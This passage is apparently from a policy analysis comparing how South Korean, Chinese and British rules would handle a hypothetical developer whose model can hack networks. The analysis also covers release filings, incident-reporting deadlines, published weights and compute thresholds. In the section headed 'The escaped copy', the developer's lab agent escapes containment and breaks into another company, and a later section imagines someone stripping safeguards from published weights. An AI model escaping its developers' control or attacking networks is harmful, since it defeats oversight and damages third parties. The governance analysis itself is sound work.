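The argument from the definitions seems stronger, because the life-cycle requirement describes what a covered company must assess, not which companies are covered. Marlow probably has no obligations until it releases the model, when it would have to assess the earlier stages too. Even on the broader reading, the duty would start only halfway through training, because the threshold is based on computation already used and the model would not reach it before then.

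The answer is clearer in China because the Interim Measures expressly exempt development and use that does not provide services to the public. In Britain, AISI could learn about the agent at this stage only if Marlow chose to share it.

### What happens to the finding at release

The three systems differ most at public release. In Shanghai, Marlow must wait for a filing number before launching. In Seoul, it must submit the results of its risk work but can launch without waiting for a reply, and in London it can launch without contacting anyone.

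Marlow's finding about cyberattacks should appear in the Korean submission. According to Baker Botts, the ministry's guidelines also include good practice for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system. The finding helps to bring the model under Article 32, because a model that could disable a hospital's computers would seem to meet the risk condition. This creates a slightly perverse incentive, since Marlow could more easily have argued that the article did not apply if it had never tested the model for hacking.

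The Chinese filing might not reveal the finding. The chatbot tests concern content, so Marlow could pass them without mentioning what its agent did. If officials learned of the danger some other way, they could probably withhold the filing number, though that power rests on practice. Marlow could also start by selling only to businesses, because Bit Wise found much lower hurdles for business services than for public ones.

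Compliance Week argues that the American and Chinese governments now both control frontier AI at release, and that Beijing could extend its existing filing system when a model like Claude Mythos appears there. For Marlow, that would help only with the chatbot, because the agent would already have worked inside the company for weeks. Compliance Week also advises companies to treat later changes as seriously as the launch, because retraining a model or connecting it to a new tool can take it beyond what the original filing covered. Marlow's chatbot, for example, might become much more dangerous once it could run code.

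AISI might know more about how well Marlow's model can hack than either of the other authorities, since it can run simulated attacks and ask for a version without safeguards. But Marlow alone would decide whether to launch it. Developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the Society for Computers & Law reports evidence that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

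British ministers have one unused power that could become relevant. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harm from illegal AI-generated content (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*, House of Commons Library briefing). The government had made none by mid-October. The power looks poorly suited to an agent that breaks into computers, given its emphasis on content.

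At release, the CAC could hold back the chatbot but would probably not test for the danger. MSIT should learn about the danger but could intervene only after launch. AISI could measure the danger if Marlow agreed, but could then only give advice.

### The escaped copy

Under the Korean draft notice, if Marlow learned of the intrusion at 9 a.m. on 1 March, it would have to report the intrusion by 9 a.m. on 2 March. If it sent that report on 2 March, it would have to describe its first response by 9 March and explain the cause and damage by 17 March.

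Marlow's earlier release of the chatbot strengthens the case for a Korean report. The release made Marlow a provider, and the life cycle of the model it provides includes testing. If the same copy had escaped before release and done the same harm to the logistics company, Marlow could have argued that the law did not yet cover it.

In China, the reporting duty in the Interim Measures concerns illegal content. Marlow's general cybersecurity duties might also apply, but it is unclear how far they cover an attack by its own agent on someone else. The theft of customer records would probably fall well short of the damage that can bring a fine of 10 million yuan. Officials might still hear about the incident informally, since Bit Wise found that they appear to stay in contact with providers after launch.

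No rule made for frontier AI in Britain would require anyone to be told. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) makes the broader complaint that developers are too free to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. In this case, the logistics company did not even use Marlow's model.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds a similar problem beyond these three countries. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions it compares have bodies that evaluate AI, but those bodies' findings have almost no legal consequences. Incident reports are so scattered that nobody sees them all. If Marlow's agent had broken into companies in Seoul, Shanghai and London on the same night, authorities might not have connected the three intrusions.

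The powers to stop the model also cover only the chatbot, not the laboratory copy that escaped. MSIT could suspend the chatbot, and the CAC could have it taken offline. MSIT could perhaps order Marlow to improve its containment if poor containment breached Article 32, but during the grace period MSIT would normally not even investigate.

### Three changes to the case

Each variant in this table changes one fact about Marlow and leaves the rest alone.

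| Change | South Korea | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow is based abroad | Covered if it serves Korean users | Covered if it serves the mainland public | No duty; access depends on Marlow and perhaps its government |
| Marlow only publishes the weights | Probably covered†, but nobody can recall the copies | Probably no generative AI filing†; export registration probably applies† | No duty; AISI can download and test the model |
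| Training took 5 × 10^25 operations | Outside the safety duty | Covered as before | No duty; AISI can still ask for access |

#### Marlow based abroad

If Marlow were based in Toronto but offered the chatbot in Korea, the Act would still apply, and Marlow might need a Korean representative. Training the model and using it internally would be even harder to bring under the Act in Toronto than in Seoul.

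The incident could still affect Korea if the escaped copy broke into a Korean company. The agent would then arguably have affected the Korean market, but Marlow would not clearly be a provider with duties under the Act† if it had never offered AI there. MSIT would also have no Korean service to suspend.

In China, Marlow would have to file only if it offered the chatbot to the mainland public. If it did not, the filing rules would give officials no information about the model, however dangerous it was.

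If Marlow moved abroad, its legal position in Britain would change little, because it had no frontier AI duty while it was in London. But AISI's access might then also depend on what another government allowed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* proposes that the promised law cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. Under this proposal, British authorities would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible and keep a power to act directly in emergencies.

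That test would suit this case better than one based on users, because a model that can attack hospitals may foreseeably harm Britain before anyone there has used it. But Britain's leverage would still be mostly commercial, since a company that sold nothing there could ignore a British order unless its own government helped enforce it.

#### Only the weights

Suppose instead that Marlow publishes the model's weights and never runs a chatbot. In Korea it probably counts as a provider†, because it has developed a model and given it to others. Some doubt remains because the draft notice does not make clear whether the duty applies to models or only to systems built from them.

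Incident reporting would work badly once Marlow had published the model. BSA points out that a developer may not know about an incident at a company that uses its model unless the company tells it, and that the draft does not specify who must report. Marlow might never learn that a stranger had removed the safeguards and used the model to break into a bank's systems. According to IAPP, Korean businesses that built services on the model would not need separate safety measures if Marlow had met its own obligations. That arrangement makes sense when the developer can update the product everyone uses, but Marlow cannot update copies it does not control.

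Marlow's own evidence might also be thin. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 (*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, 2026). Only one family met all four of the evaluation practices they checked, and most met none. They argue that developers mostly use tests designed for closed models, which do not account for the particular risks of published weights.

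In China, Marlow would probably not need to make a generative AI filing, but it would probably have to register the release as an export because the model exceeds the proposed compute criterion for export control†. The commerce ministry could therefore learn the model's destination without learning that the model could attack a network.

In this variant, AISI would no longer need Marlow's permission to test the model. But it would get the model at the same time as everyone else, and nobody could recall the copies, whatever it found.

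#### A capable model with less compute

In the last variant, Marlow trains a model with the same hacking ability using 5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the original run and half the Korean threshold. Article 32 would not apply, even if MSIT had written proof that the model could shut down a power station. Marlow would have to tell users that the chatbot runs on AI, but would not have to send MSIT a safety report on it.

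The same model is at five times the EU threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* suggests that the gap between the EU and Korean thresholds could make obligations incompatible for companies operating in several markets. Marlow's obligations would be compatible, since it could meet both by notifying the European Commission and sending the Korean ministry nothing. The difficulty would be for Korean officials, who would have to rely on another authority for information about a model their own citizens were using.

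The Chinese filing would not change, because it depends on public reach, and its tests would have the same weakness. AISI uses training compute to help decide which models to examine, so a smaller training run might attract less attention at first, but evidence of hacking ability would probably matter more.

The gaps are largest when the changes are combined. If Marlow trained the smaller model in Toronto and published only its weights, it would need no safety report in Korea, probably no filing in China and nothing in Britain. A company in Shanghai that put the model in a public chatbot would still have to submit it to the CAC for content testing. AISI could download the model and test its ability to attack networks, if it had staff available.
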